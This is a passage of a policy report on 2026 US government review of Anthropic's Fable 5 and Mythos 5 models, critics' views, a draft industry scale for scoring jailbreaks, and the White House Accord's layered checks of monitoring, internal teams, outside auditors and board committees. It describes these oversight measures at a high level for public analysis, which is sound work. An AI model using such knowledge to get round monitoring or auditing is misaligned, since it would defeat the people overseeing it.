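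Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The order of 2 June had not made such approval compulsory. An official told Axios that any future model as capable as Mythos would need to go through the administration, and another person described the result as a "de-facto licensing regime". The government had used a separate legal power, so it had not broken its own order. But a developer deciding whether to volunteer for review would now have to consider what might happen if it refused.

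Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, and the Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk". Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it*, reports that some observers saw the export controls as further punishment, while others said Anthropic had invited them by advertising how dangerous its model was. Sacks denied any link to the Pentagon dispute. Without a published standard, outsiders could not check whether the government would have treated another company the same way.

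The main criticism from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, was that nobody knew what had made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. Cato dislikes FDA-style approval for AI, but points out that the FDA has to follow an established process and decide on technical grounds about specific risks. It considers the informal system worse than a formal one in some ways, because a company has almost no way to dispute a decision. It wants Congress to write clear rules.

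The NRC's "adequate protection" standard isn't defined by a number either, but the agency publishes the rules a plant must follow and has to defend its decisions in court. Anthropic says it, too, wants the government to have the power to block unsafe releases under a transparent process set out in law.

Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, have begun to draft a common scale for jailbreaks. It would score each jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily others could find it. The first criterion measures marginal risk, and based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon jailbreak would score low on it. The scale would give companies and officials a shared way to describe the evidence. The draft doesn't yet specify which score would justify taking a model offline, and it is being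 written by companies that sell AI models.

The government's own review remained secret. In September the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies asked Trump to publish the voluntary framework that his June order had called for (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)).

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. A company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and make sure they don't break into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor should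 check it again. A committee of independent board members should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord creates no legal duties, but it leaves open the possibility of later laws. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a formal version of industry self-regulation. It also reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

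The first version had no dates. On 3 December the companies, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI, agreed on some with the administration. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, give the details:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls |
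| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

Hiring an outside auditor is a real step beyond company policies that nobody else checks. But Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Under the accord, they assess whether a company's controls work. The accord doesn't specify how likely a serious harm must be before a company has to hold a model back, so an auditor could find that the controls work as designed even if the company designed them for a far higher tolerance of risk than the public would accept.
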